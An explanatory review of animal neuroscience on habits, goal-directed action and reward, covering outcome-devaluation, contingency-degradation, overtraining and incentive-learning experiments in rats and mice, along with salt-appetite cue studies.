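# Habits, goals and reward: what neuroscience shows about whether mammalian brains pursue reward itself

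## What reward, goal and habit mean, and what is being asked

Instrumental behaviour is behaviour that an animal learns because of its consequences. For example, a rat learns to press a lever because doing so delivers food. Psychologists and neuroscientists divide instrumental behaviour into habits and goal-directed actions. In a habit, a cue triggers the response regardless of how much the animal currently values the result. In a goal-directed action, the animal acts because it knows what the action produces and currently wants it. Rats and people are capable of both, and the two can look the same to an observer.

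Food, water and other good results also set off brain activity that changes what the animal will do later. Much of this activity involves dopamine, a chemical messenger that certain midbrain cells release. Researchers commonly describe dopamine as a reward signal. Does the animal act to get the food, the pleasure of eating it, or the reward signal itself? Or does the signal shape behaviour without the animal aiming at it? Much of the difficulty in answering comes from the word "reward".

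### Four things called reward

*Cultural Incentive Learning* points out that researchers use terms such as goal, value, reward and incentive inconsistently, even in competing theories within one discipline. *Reward processing differences in autism* uses "reward" for both a pleasant experience and the thing that causes it. *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention* uses it as shorthand for pleasure, learning and motivation together. When a hungry rat presses a lever and eats the pellet, at least four things in that episode are called reward.

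One meaning of "reward" is the *outcome*, the thing outside the brain that an action produces, such as a food pellet. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) uses the word in this sense when it describes rewards as objects that bring about learning, approach, choice and emotion.

Another meaning of reward is the pleasure of eating, or *hedonic response*. A rat cannot report pleasure, so experimenters infer it from the animal's face. Sweet tastes make human infants lick their lips and move their mouths and tongues rhythmically, bitter tastes make them gape and shake their heads, and rats share some of these reactions (Berridge 2018, *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*). Berridge calls the reaction "liking", in quotation marks, and it may or may not come with a conscious feeling.

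The *reward signal* is the brain activity that follows the outcome and changes what the rat will do later. This activity may not be the same as pleasure. Berridge and his colleagues assumed in the 1980s that it was, but changed their minds after they destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains. The rats lost all motivation to eat, yet their facial reactions to sweetness stayed normal. Those reactions can't settle whether the rats consciously enjoyed the taste, but the finding makes it hard to treat dopamine and "liking" as the same thing.

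Finally, before the pellet drops, the rat's brain must hold some *value estimate*, a prediction of how good pressing will turn out to be. It can be wrong or out of date. *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption* relates this estimate to the distinction in economics between decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in a choice, and experienced utility, the pleasure the outcome gives when it comes.

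The claim that mammals pursue reward is close to a truism if "reward" means outcomes such as food and water. If "reward" means the brain's reward signal, the claim is that brains are organised to obtain that signal, which is a much stronger claim and a disputed one.

### Habit

The oldest scientific account of instrumental behaviour leaves out goals. In 1911, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that when satisfaction closely follows a response, the response becomes "more firmly connected with the situation" and more likely to recur there. Discomfort weakens the connection. (Appalachian State University's *Thorndike's Law of Effect* reproduces the full wording.) In this account, the animal learns a link between a stimulus and a response, and the food that built the link is not part of it. The strengthening of such a link by what follows the response is called *reinforcement*.

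Clark Hull proposed in 1943 that satisfaction consists of the reduction of a drive, an unpleasant state of need. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) explains that, in Hull's theory, a fall in drive strengthens stimulus-response links, and the tendency to respond at any moment equals habit strength multiplied by current drive. Hull also held that hunger, thirst and sex all feed one general drive, so a response that a rat learned while hungry should persist when the rat is thirsty instead. Such responses did persist to some extent, and even mild footshock could increase responding. But the needs were not fully interchangeable, which the theory has difficulty explaining because it doesn't let behaviour depend on which need is pressing.

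Thorndike's law is still accepted, but only as an account of habits. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) accepts stimulus-response learning as a way to think about automatic behaviour, but not as a complete theory of instrumental learning, because rats often act with the outcome in mind. He also considers habits useful because a routine that runs without thought leaves working memory free for other things.

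### Goal-directed action

Edward Tolman opposed the stimulus-response theorists of the first half of the twentieth century, and some of the evidence for his side came from rats that learned without any reward. If a rat explores a maze with no food in it, and food is later put at one end, it learns the route faster than a rat that is new to the maze. The first rat had already learned something about the layout, which Tolman called a map, while nothing was reinforcing its turns.

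Modern researchers have turned this idea into a definition. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, give two criteria for a goal-directed action:

- The action reflects knowledge of the relationship between the action and its consequences.
- The animal desires the outcome at the moment of choice.

An action is goal-directed only if the animal knows that the action produces an outcome and wants that outcome. A thirsty rat that doesn't know a lever delivers water cannot be pressing it in order to drink, and neither can a rat that knows this but has just drunk its fill. *The Mixed Instrumental Controller* describes a thirsty rat in a T-shaped maze with water at the left end. Under goal-directed control, the rat turns left because it predicts water there and wants it. After enough rewarded left turns, it can turn left out of habit even when the water is no longer there.

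Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013), in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, define a goal as the internal representation of an outcome that the animal has currently chosen as its target because of the outcome's motivational value. When an animal works for a food pellet, the pellet is the outcome, and the goal is the animal's representation of the pellet when that representation steers its behaviour.

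Experimenters test the two criteria by making the outcome unwanted, or by delivering it whether or not the animal acts, and seeing whether the animal then acts less. If it does, that is good evidence of goal-directed control. Turner and Balleine (2023) warn in *Stimulus control of habits* that finding no drop is weaker evidence of habit, because it is a null result and a confused rat would produce it too.

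### Prediction error, and two ways to arrive at a value

Much of the neuroscience rests on reinforcement learning, a branch of mathematics and computer science about how a system can learn from reward and punishment which actions to choose. Its central quantity is the *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected:

δ = r − V

Here r is a number for how good the result was, V is the number the animal expected, and δ (delta) is the error, r minus V. After each experience the learner moves V a fraction of the way towards r. Suppose a pellet counts as 1, the rat starts by expecting nothing, and the fraction is one fifth. The first pellet gives an error of 1 and raises V to 0.2. The second gives an error of 0.8 and raises V to 0.36. After ten pellets V is near 0.9, so another pellet would give an error of only about 0.1. If no pellet comes next,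 the error is about −0.9 and V falls. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that dopamine neurons behave roughly this way, with activity that rises when a reward is better than predicted, does not change when the reward is fully predicted, and dips when it is worse. This pattern is why the dopamine response is called a teaching signal.

Reward seldom follows every action, so a useful V has to include all the reward that will follow from an action. Waiting to add up that reward would take too long. The usual solution, which Dolan and Dayan describe, is to use the prediction at the next step as an estimate of all the reward still to come. The prediction of reward then spreads backwards, one step at a time, from the food to the earliest cue that predicts it.

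*Model-free learning* uses prediction errors to store a value for each action in each situation, without recording what the action produces. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* compares these stored values to a look-up table and treats model-free learning as a modern version of Thorndike's law. Choosing is quick because the animal only has to compare a few stored values. But each value reflects the conditions under which the animal learned it. If a rat learned the value of pressing a lever while hungry, the stored value stays high after a large meal and falls only when the rat presses again and gets a pellet that is now worth little to it. This is why researchers usually pair model-free learning with habit.

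*Model-based planning* uses knowledge of what leads to what. The animal predicts the outcome of each action, judges what that outcome is worth now, and picks the best action. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* gives an example in which an action has a 40 per cent chance of leading to a state that is worth 10 to reach, which adds 4 to the action's value. If the worth of reaching that state drops to zero, so does its contribution, at once and without any new trial. Planning of this kind meets both criteria for goal-directed action. It also takes a lot of computation, because the possibilities multiply with every further step. With two options at each choice, ten choices in a row make 1,024 sequences. Dolan and Dayan place the two methods at the ends of a spectrum, and people in their experiments often show a mixture.

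A planner and a model-free learner both maximise predicted reward, but the equations don't define what the reward term r measures. It could be food obtained, pleasure, or activity in some group of neurons. Evidence that an animal plans therefore doesn't, by itself, show what it is planning for.

### Three hypotheses

The *training hypothesis* is that the reward signal only trains behaviour. It strengthens or weakens whatever the animal has just done, and the animal never pursues the signal itself. On the *outcome hypothesis*, the animal's goals are things like food, water and salt, and the state of its body sets how much each is worth. Water, for example, is worth more to a thirsty rat. On the *reward-as-goal hypothesis*, the animal pursues the reward signal itself, or the pleasure, and food is a means of getting it.

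Food, pleasure and the reward signal normally occur together, but a thought experiment can separate them. A hungry rat has two levers. One delivers food, but the experimenter blocks the reward signal that would normally follow. The other triggers the signal without delivering food.

If the training hypothesis fully explains the rat's behaviour, the rat will press the signal lever more and more, because each press strengthens the tendency to press again. Food will not strengthen its tendency to press the food lever, however badly it needs to eat. Under the outcome hypothesis, a hungry rat should choose the food lever, with or without the signal, once it knows which lever gives food and has learned from past meals what food is worth when it is hungry. It should lose interest in that lever when it is full, and should never have much interest in the signal lever. The reward-as-goal hypothesis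 also predicts that the rat will choose the signal lever, but because it knows what the lever does and wants that result. Testing the version in which pleasure is the goal requires a different comparison, where one lever gives food without pleasure and the other gives pleasure without food.

Two of the three hypotheses thus predict that a rat will press for the signal alone, so heavy pressing cannot distinguish between them. The two criteria for goal-directed action could, with the signal treated as the outcome. If the signal starts to arrive whether or not the rat presses, a rat that was pressing to get it should slow down, while a rat with a trained response to the sight of the lever should carry on for some time. If a new route to the signal opens, one the rat has learned about but never taken, only a rat that wants the signal has a reason to take it.

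Separating the outcome from the pleasure is harder still, because hunger makes food both more useful and more enjoyable. Burton and Balleine take a position between the hypotheses. In their account, eating a food produces an emotional response, and the animal learns what the food is worth by linking the food to that response. The brain would then use pleasure, or something like it, to value the pellet, but the pellet would still be the goal. In most ordinary situations, such a rat would behave like one that eats only for the pleasure.

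The hypotheses can be true together. The training and outcome hypotheses are easily compatible, because a signal could train habits while food and water serve as the goals of planned action. Theorists still dispute whether a learner trained by reward must also come to aim at reward. Each hypothesis could also be right about different behaviour in the same animal. A lever press that a rat has repeated a thousand times may be purely a product of training, while the rat's search for water in an unfamiliar place may aim at water. A person who takes a drug may be pursuing the feeling it gives.

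## Animal tests that devalue the outcome or break its link to the action

### Devaluing the outcome

In an outcome devaluation test, experimenters must make the animal stop wanting the outcome without giving it any new experience of the action. They do this in three steps.

First, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then removes the lever and makes the pellets unwanted, usually by letting the rat eat some and injecting it with lithium chloride, a salt that makes it feel sick. After several such pairings, the rat refuses the pellets. Control rats get the same pellets and injections, but on different days, so they are sick just as often without learning to avoid the pellets. Finally, in what psychologists call an *extinction test*, all the rats can press the lever again, but pressing delivers nothing. If the rats that refuse pellets press less than the control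 rats, their pressing was at least partly goal-directed.

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) first reported this effect. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets, and those that later learned to avoid the pellets pressed less in extinction, when pressing no longer delivered pellets. *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) reports that other researchers have since found the same effect in monkeys and people.

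The lever has to be absent while the rat gets sick, because otherwise the sickness might punish pressing. It matters even more that no pellets come during the test. If a rat has learned only that pressing is worth 0.9, and it moves this value one fifth of the way towards each new result, then a disgusting pellet that counts as −1 lowers the value to 0.52. A second lowers it to about 0.22 and a third to just below zero. This rat would soon stop pressing without ever having known what the lever produced. When no pellets come, both groups slow down as they find that pressing gets them nothing. Since pressing has the same result for both groups, a difference between them at the start of the test has to come from what they learned earlier.

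Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat as much of it as it wants just before the test. The effect wears off, so they can test the same animal twice, once when it is full of the food it worked for and once when it is full of another food. Testing it after the other food controls for a general drop in hunger.

### Two actions and two foods

An experiment with one lever leaves some doubt about what the rat knows, because a rat that has come to dislike pellets may dislike the whole box where it got them and do less of everything there. Mannella and colleagues describe the standard remedy, which is to train two actions for two foods. The rat presses a lever for pellets and pulls a chain for sucrose solution. The experimenter lets it fill up on one food and then offers the lever and the chain together, in extinction. A rat full of pellets presses the lever less and keeps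 pulling the chain, while a rat full of sucrose does the opposite.

The training doesn't take long. In *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, rats learned a lever press and a tilting action, one for grain pellets and the other for sucrose pellets, over twelve daily sessions. Each session ended after 30 rewards or 30 minutes. Every action earned food in the first four sessions, and each had a one-in-five chance of earning it in the next four.

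To favour the chain on the first occasion after filling up on pellets, a rat must have stored a connection between the lever and pellets in particular, and it must be able to combine this with the fact that it no longer wants pellets. A memory that held only how good each action is would not be enough. Suppose that training has left both actions with a stored value of 0.8. Eating a bowl of pellets changes neither value, because the rat hasn't pressed the lever or pulled the chain since training. Fullness might weaken all responding, as a fall in Hull's general drive would, but if it halved both values to 0.4, the rat would still have no reason to prefer the chain. A more elaborate memory might hold one value for pressing when hungry and another for pressing when full of pellets, but the rat could only have learned the second by pressing while full of pellets, which it has never done.

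The link between an action and its outcome can be quite detailed. In one set of experiments, thirsty rats made several responses for fluids that differed only in a minor flavouring. After the experimenters paired one flavour with illness, the rats made fewer of the responses that had produced that flavour. All the fluids would have relieved thirst, so remembering only that a response produced "something to drink" would not explain the change.

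Rats therefore represent specific outcomes and use those representations to choose, so the training hypothesis can't be the whole explanation of instrumental behaviour. But the result doesn't show that the pellet is what the rat ultimately wants. A rat that wanted only the pleasure of eating, or the reward signal, and knew pellets as one way of getting it, would also leave the lever once pellets stopped providing it. The result also doesn't rule out a general goal of reward behind both foods. A rat that chooses between pellets and sucrose must compare them on some scale, and the experiment doesn't show whether the rat uses that scale only to compare foods or seeks what the scale measures.

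The result also doesn't show that the rat knows *pressing* produces pellets. A lever that regularly comes before pellets may become a signal for them, and a rat that no longer wants pellets might then lose interest in the lever itself. This would still require a memory of pellets in particular.

### Breaking the link

Contingency degradation tests more directly whether a trained animal knows that pressing produces pellets. The animal starts to get pellets whether or not it presses. Mannella and colleagues report that it then presses less, even though the pellets have not lost their value.

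Psychologists often measure the link between an action and an outcome as a difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(outcome given the action) − P(outcome given no action)

Suppose a rat has a 5 per cent chance of a pellet in each second that it presses, and no chance otherwise. The difference between these chances, ΔP, is 0.05. The experimenter then adds a 5 per cent chance of a free pellet in each second without a press. ΔP falls to zero, although each press still brings a pellet as often as before and the rat gets more food in total. If pressing depended only on how often a pellet followed a press, the rat should keep pressing at the same rate. A rat that has learned how pressing affects its chance of a pellet should slow down, because pressing no longer improves that chance.

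Stimulus-response learning could still explain why a rat presses less when pellets come free. Free pellets also reinforce whatever else the rat happens to be doing, such as waiting by the food tray, and those responses interfere with pressing. Using two actions and two foods helps test this explanation too. If only the pellets come free, waiting at the tray should interfere about equally with lever pressing and chain pulling, so a drop in lever pressing alone suggests that the rat knows which action earns which food. However, the rat may also press less because it has eaten many free pellets and is getting tired of them.

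A stronger version, the *omission test*, makes ΔP negative. The outcome arrives by itself at regular intervals, but each press delays it, so the animal gets the outcome most often by not pressing the lever.

### Overtraining

Both effects can disappear with enough practice. Adams reported in 1982 that rats with extended training kept pressing a lever for a food they had learned to avoid, and researchers have since treated overtraining as the standard way to produce a habit.

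In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with mice whose heads they held still, so that later experiments could follow the same brain cells under a microscope as a habit forms. The 27 mice pressed a lever for a nutritional drink, flavoured with chocolate for some and vanilla for others. All the mice first learned to press when every press produced a drink, then trained for a day with a drink becoming available every 15 seconds on average. One group then trained for two more days and the other for seven, with a drink becoming available about every 30 seconds. Before each devaluation test, a mouse had 45 minutes to drink as much as it liked of its training flavour or the other flavour. It then spent ten minutes with the levers but no drinks.

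The mice with two days of training pressed less after filling up on their own flavour than after filling up on the other, while the mice with seven days pressed about equally after either. Manusky and colleagues then gave both groups an omission test, in which a drink arrived every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed, which restarted the clock. The briefly trained mice cut down their pressing. The overtrained mice kept pressing throughout the hour, so they got fewer drinks, and they still pressed more than the others the next day.

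In the omission test, the overtrained mice delayed the drink by pressing, along with any pleasure or reward signal it would have brought, so their pressing served none of the goals under discussion. The training hypothesis predicts this sort of behaviour. The omission and devaluation tests together make a better case for habit than either would alone. The omission result could also mean that the mice wanted the drink but were slow to notice the new rule, because a week of training had given them more evidence for the old one. This doesn't explain the devaluation result, because a firm belief that pressing produces chocolate drink gives mice no reason to press when they are already full of it.

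*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that in many experiments, actions stayed goal-directed even after overtraining. One reason may be the number of actions available. Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, review an experiment in which rats had two levers at once, each for a different outcome, and stayed goal-directed through extensive training. Other rats, which had one lever and got the second outcome for free, formed habits. This is a problem for experimenters, because the two-action design that gives the clearest evidence of goals also seems to make habits less likely.

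### Ratio schedules, interval schedules and the rate of reward

Habits also depend on the *schedule*, the rule that determines which presses produce a pellet. On a ratio schedule, reward depends on the number of presses. For example, each press might have a one-in-five chance of producing a pellet. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available after a delay, perhaps a minute on average, and the next press delivers it. Hu and colleagues note that interval schedules generally produce habits more readily, even when experimenters match the amount of training or the chance that a press is rewarded.

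Dickinson's explanation starts from what an animal gains by working harder. Let B be the number of presses per minute. On the ratio schedule above, the rat earns B/5 pellets per minute. On the one-minute interval schedule, if its presses fall at random moments, it earns about

1 / (1 + 1/B)

pellets per minute. If the rat doubles its rate from 10 presses a minute to 20, its earnings on the ratio schedule double from 2 pellets a minute to 4. On the interval schedule they rise only from 0.91 to 0.95. The rat on the interval schedule therefore sees little connection between how much it presses and how much it gets. Dickinson proposed that goal-directed control depends on experiencing this connection and that habit takes over where the connection is weak. His proposal covers overtraining as well, since a practised rat presses at a steady rate and so has little chance to see what happens when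 the rate changes.

Bouton remarks that surprisingly few experiments have tested whether this is what creates habits, and some results from his own laboratory are hard to reconcile with it. His group let rats earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was on. Even after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, devaluing the pellets still reduced pressing, whereas rats that can press at any time may form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. The difference depended on how predictable the pellets were. In the original procedure, rats earned a pellet during only about half of the tones. When the experimenters ensured that rats earned at least one during every tone, while keeping the total number of rewarded presses equal, the rats formed a habit.

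On Dickinson's account, neither group should have formed a habit easily, because the rats pressed and got pellets during the tone and did neither in the silence, which keeps the correlation between pressing and pellets high. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to a response once they can predict its result, and that responses they don't attend to become habits. But when the cue was the lever sliding into the box instead of a tone, habits formed whether or not the pellets were predictable, and Bouton does not claim to fully understand why.

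Hu and colleagues asked whether frequent reward makes habits more or less likely. In an earlier experiment with a single lever, rats rewarded about every 15 seconds were sensitive to devaluation after moderate training. Rats rewarded about every 45 seconds became sensitive only after more training, so their early pressing was habit-like.

Each of Hu and colleagues' three experiments used 24 male rats and 15 training sessions. The rats had two levers, presented one at a time. In the first experiment, one lever earned food pellets and the other a vanilla-sucrose solution. For half the rats, an outcome became available every 15 seconds on average. For the other half, the average wait had reached 90 seconds by the end of training. The experimenters then paired one outcome with lithium chloride and the other with a harmless salt solution. In the extinction test, the rats on the slow schedule pressed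 less for the devalued outcome than for the other. The rats on the fast schedule pressed about equally for both, so their pressing looked habitual. When presses earned the outcomes again in a later test, these rats also pressed less for the devalued one, which showed that the aversion had worked.

But the rats on the fast schedule had also earned about 1,400 outcomes, against 470 for the slow group. The second experiment swapped these totals by changing how long each lever stayed in the box, and both groups were then sensitive to devaluation. So the rats formed a habit only when rewards were both frequent and numerous. The evidence for this is limited, because although devaluation had a significant effect in only one group in the first experiment, the difference between the two groups' effects was not significant (p = 0.09).

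In the third experiment, both levers earned the same pellets, one on the fast schedule and the other on the slow one, and the rats earned fewer pellets from the fast lever. Devaluation had a larger effect on pressing the fast lever. Yet the rats that had learned to avoid pellets also kept pressing the fast lever more, relative to their earlier rates, than the slow one. Hu and colleagues speculate that frequent reward strengthens both goal-directed control and habit. If they are right, a single lever press can be partly goal-directed and partly habitual, and the pressing that remains after devaluation roughly measures the habitual part.

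### Insensitivity that may not be habit

In all of these studies, the experimenters inferred habit when pressing did not drop. Turner and Balleine consider this weak evidence. An animal might also keep pressing because it has learned very little so far.

Iguchi, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested rats after 2, 8, 16 or 31 daily sessions on a one-minute interval schedule. An hour of free access to the training food reduced pressing only in the rats with 16 sessions. It had no reliable effect after 31 sessions, which is the usual result of overtraining. It also had no reliable effect after 2 or 8 sessions, when behaviour should be goal-directed on the standard account.

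To find out whether the early pressing was a habit, Iguchi and colleagues gave the rats a choice between the familiar lever and one that had never delivered food. Rats with only 2 sessions of training pressed both, with no reliable preference. After 31 sessions, rats pressed the familiar lever almost exclusively, and in bursts. So two different states produced the same result in the devaluation test, and the early one looks more like exploration than habit. Low rates of pressing may also have hidden an effect of devaluation in the early groups, because rats with less training pressed less when the food was still attractive, which left less room for a drop.

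Other laboratories have found sensitivity to devaluation after very little training, and Iguchi and colleagues suggest that their albino rats were slow learners. They also note that no one had compared devaluation by illness with devaluation by satiety to see which is more likely to reveal a habit. They advise caution about calling a response habitual based on a devaluation test alone, especially after few training sessions.

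A better test would look for behaviour that habit would produce but confusion would not. For instance, the cue for a habit should trigger one particular response. Turner and Balleine trained rats to press two levers for pellets, with cues that each favoured one lever, and then paired the pellets with illness. The rats' choices depended on the cue but not on whether they still wanted pellets. A merely confused rat would have had no reason to keep matching levers to cues.

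### Habits that turn back into actions

A rat that has formed a habit by every available test may have lost its knowledge of the outcome, or may still have it but not use it. Bouton's group has tried to find out which by moving rats between boxes that look, smell and feel different and are in different parts of the laboratory. In one experiment, rats were trained to press a lever in box A until it became a habit. For some of the rats, the experimenters then paired the pellets with illness in all the boxes, so that the aversion would be present everywhere. They extinguished the pressing in box B. When the rats went into a third box, C, pressing returned, but the rats that had learned to avoid pellets now pressed less than the others, which showed that the response was goal-directed again.

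In another experiment, rats had a little training to press a lever in box A, enough to make pressing goal-directed, and then much more in box B. After devaluation, they pressed out of habit in B, but their pressing in A was still goal-directed. Goal-directed actions stayed goal-directed in other boxes, while habits tended to stay tied to the box where they formed.

Unexpected food can have the same effect as a new box. Bouton's group gave overtrained rats a single session in which the lever produced sucrose pellets instead of the usual grain, or grain instead of sucrose, and their pressing became sensitive to devaluation of the original food. Unexpected pellets delivered in a different box also had this effect, even when the rats did nothing to earn them.

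These findings are difficult for any theory in which a habit replaces the knowledge behind it, an assumption that Bouton points out Perez and Dickinson make in *A Theory of Actions and Habits*. A rat that had lost the knowledge that pressing the lever produces a pellet could not regain it just by being moved to an unfamiliar box. Bouton proposes instead that the habit suppresses the older knowledge in the place where the habit formed, much as extinction suppresses a response without erasing it. If so, whether a response counts as a habit depends on where and when the experimenter tests it, as well as on how much training the rat has had.

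It could also explain some of the failures to find habits after overtraining, since something in the procedure may have turned a real habit back into a goal-directed action. But almost any failure could be explained this way, and a devaluation test alone can't distinguish a habit that never formed from one that formed and then reverted.

Even the test procedure can do this. In one of Bouton's experiments, overtrained rats kept pressing for pellets they had learned to avoid. Other rats with the same training and aversion pressed less after unexpectedly getting a different kind of pellet in their home cages for half an hour just before the test. Tests that use satiety always begin with a meal of this kind. Manusky and colleagues fed their mice before both devaluation tests and still found habits, so a meal doesn't always break a habit. But they had already made both flavours familiar to the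 mice, and a less expected meal might have had a different effect.

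## Animal tests that change hunger, thirst or salt need

In a devaluation test, the experimenter makes one food unwanted. Experimenters can instead change what the animal needs, for example by training a rat while it is hungry and testing it while it is thirsty. If the rat knows what its actions produce and wants whatever its body currently needs, its behaviour should change as soon as its needs do. In some experiments it does, even when the outcome is something the rat has only ever found disgusting. In others, the rat behaves as before until it has tasted the outcome in its new state.

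### Incentive learning

In the late 1980s, Dickinson and his colleague Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sucrose solution and the other for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them in extinction, with neither outcome delivered. Of the two, only sucrose solution relieves thirst. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) reports that the rats favoured the action that had produced sucrose only if they had already consumed both outcomes while thirsty. Rats without that experience performed the two actions about equally.

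Dickinson and Dawson called the missing step *incentive learning*. An animal learns how good an outcome is in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state. Tolman had argued for something similar in 1949.

Balleine found the same thing when he changed only how hungry the rats were. He gave half the rats pellets when they were not hungry, then trained all of them to press a lever for pellets while hungry. Before the extinction test, he let some rats from each half eat freely. The well-fed rats that had eaten pellets when not hungry pressed less. The other well-fed rats pressed as much as rats that were still hungry.

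Lopez and colleagues repeated this with thirst, in two experiments with 16 rats each that differed only in which sweet or starchy drink the rats worked for. For six days, the rats alternated between having free access to water and going without it for 22.5 hours. Half of them tried the drink on their thirsty days and half on the other days. All the rats then learned to press a lever for the drink while thirsty. Before a 30-minute extinction test, half of each group could drink as much water as they liked. The results for the two experiments together were as follows:

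| Rats first had the drink while | Rats took the test while | Presses in the test, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| not thirsty | not thirsty | 40% |
| thirsty | not thirsty | 107% |
| not thirsty | thirsty | 66% |
| thirsty | thirsty | 53% |

Only the rats that were not thirsty both when they first had the drink and when they were tested pressed reliably less than the rest. Rats that were not thirsty at the test but had been thirsty when they first had the drink pressed at least as much as the thirsty rats. When the lever started to produce the drink again, both groups that were not thirsty pressed less, relative to their training rates, than the thirsty groups did. So the drink had become less attractive to both groups, but the rats that had first had it while thirsty had to get it again before this affected their pressing.

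The early tasting could not have weakened lever pressing directly, because it took place before the rats had seen the lever. But the rats might have come to value the whole box less. To rule this out, Lopez and colleagues gave 36 other rats two drinks, one on days when they were thirsty and the other on days when they had free water. They then taught the rats to earn one drink with a lever and the other with a chain. When these rats were no longer thirsty, they did less of the action that had produced the drink they knew from days with free water.

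Burton and Balleine list many other changes, including those in drug state, body temperature and sexual motivation, that affect instrumental actions only after the animal has experienced the outcome again. They also include devaluation in this list. In several experiments that paired sucrose with illness, only the rats that tasted sucrose again afterwards pressed less for it. The usual devaluation procedures provide this experience incidentally. A rat that gets sick after each of several meals of pellets tastes them again at the second meal, and a rat that fills up on pellets keeps tasting them as they lose their appeal.

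Even ordinary hunger and thirst seem to need some of this learning. Burton and Balleine describe experiments in which hungry rat pups did not look for food unless they had previously eaten while deprived of it. The same was true of thirst and water.

In one exception, thirsty rats learned one action for sucrose solution and another for salt water, and they favoured the sucrose action as soon as they were hungry. The experimenters attributed this exception to how hunger and thirst interact. Thirsty rats eat less, so these rats may already have been somewhat hungry when they first drank the sucrose.

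*Motivational control after extended instrumental training* confirmed Balleine's result in rats that ate the pellets without being hungry between training and testing, but the size of the effect depended on how much training the rats had received. In Burton and Balleine's account, changes in need directly affect habits but not goal-directed actions. A well-practised rat that presses less after a large meal may therefore do so because hunger no longer drives the habit, not because the rat has considered what pressing produces.

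### A cue for disgusting salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, studied the need for sodium, the part of salt that the body requires. Laboratory rats hardly ever have this need because their feed contains plenty of sodium. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, point out that experimenters can therefore create a need that is new to the rat.

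Robinson and Berridge fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid straight into their mouths. After a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, the rat got a pulse of 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A lever in the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before a pulse of sucrose solution. Nothing followed a third lever. The rats' actions on the levers didn't affect what they got, so this was *Pavlovian conditioning*, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another.

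The rats learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached the sucrose lever and nibbled it. After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt. The next day, they presented the levers without any liquid.

The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pushed it down more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. They had not tasted the solution since the injections, and they had never tasted it as anything but disgusting. They showed no more interest than before in the sucrose lever or the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. (In 21 other rats, the salt lever and the salt appetite together increased activity in several regions linked to dopamine.)

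The experimenters then delivered the strong salt solution again, and the rats made 40 times as many "liking" movements of the tongue and paws as on any previous day. Five days later, when the rats' sodium levels were back to normal, the lever attracted them much less, although they hadn't been given the strong solution in the meantime.

Model-free learning can't easily explain this, because every previous encounter should have lowered the value of the salt lever. A rat relying on stored values would have needed to taste the salt and like it, probably several times, before it approached. The training hypothesis can't easily explain it either, since nothing had reinforced approaching this lever. Robinson and Berridge accept that learning to approach the sucrose lever may have made it easier for the rats to find another lever attractive, but that doesn't explain why they approached the salt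 lever and not the third one.

Salt need can also change which place a rat prefers. Stouffer and White (2005), in *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, let rats drink salt solution in one compartment and water in another on alternate days. When both compartments were empty, salt-deprived rats preferred the one where they had drunk salt, and other rats preferred the one where they had drunk water. When the experimenters swapped which rats were salt-deprived, the preferences reversed.

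### Whether salt is special

The salt rats responded to a new need immediately, whereas Dickinson and Dawson's thirsty rats did not, possibly because salt is a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* suggests that salt may be the only food that can act as either a punishment or a reinforcer depending on what the body needs. Animals need salt to survive, and evolution may have given them a way to recognise it before they have learned its value.

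But rats can also respond immediately to cues for other things. Burton and Balleine describe a cue that came before a nutritious liquid while rats were hungry. When the rats were later thirsty, the cue made them work harder, even though they had not drunk the liquid while thirsty. The same change from hunger to thirst had no immediate effect on which action Dickinson and Dawson's rats chose.

Actions that produce salt can also require incentive learning. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier work in which salt-deprived rats did not take actions that would have got them salt until they had tasted salt while deprived. So the important difference seems to be between responding to a cue and choosing an action, rather than between salt and sugar.

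### Separate routes for cues and actions

Burton and Balleine explain this difference by proposing that cues and actions get their value in separate ways. A cue for food or drink has a direct connection to the brain systems for hunger, thirst and other needs, so a change in need immediately changes the response to the cue. The outcome of an action lacks this connection, and its value comes from the emotional response the animal had when it consumed the outcome. That value can't change until the animal consumes the outcome again in its new state.

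They also use this emotional response to distinguish *reward* from *reinforcement*. In their terms, reward is the emotional feedback that makes an outcome worth pursuing as a goal, which is close to the hedonic response. Reinforcement strengthens habits and doesn't need any emotion. Eating one pellet can provide both, by teaching the rat how good pellets are when it is hungry and by strengthening its habit of pressing whenever the lever is there.

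Dickinson and Balleine had already proposed a similar division in *Motivational control of goal-directed action* (1994). They argued that the effect of Pavlovian cues on behaviour depends on how relevant their outcomes are to the animal's current needs, even if the animal has no earlier experience in that state, while the value of an action's outcome depends on incentive learning.

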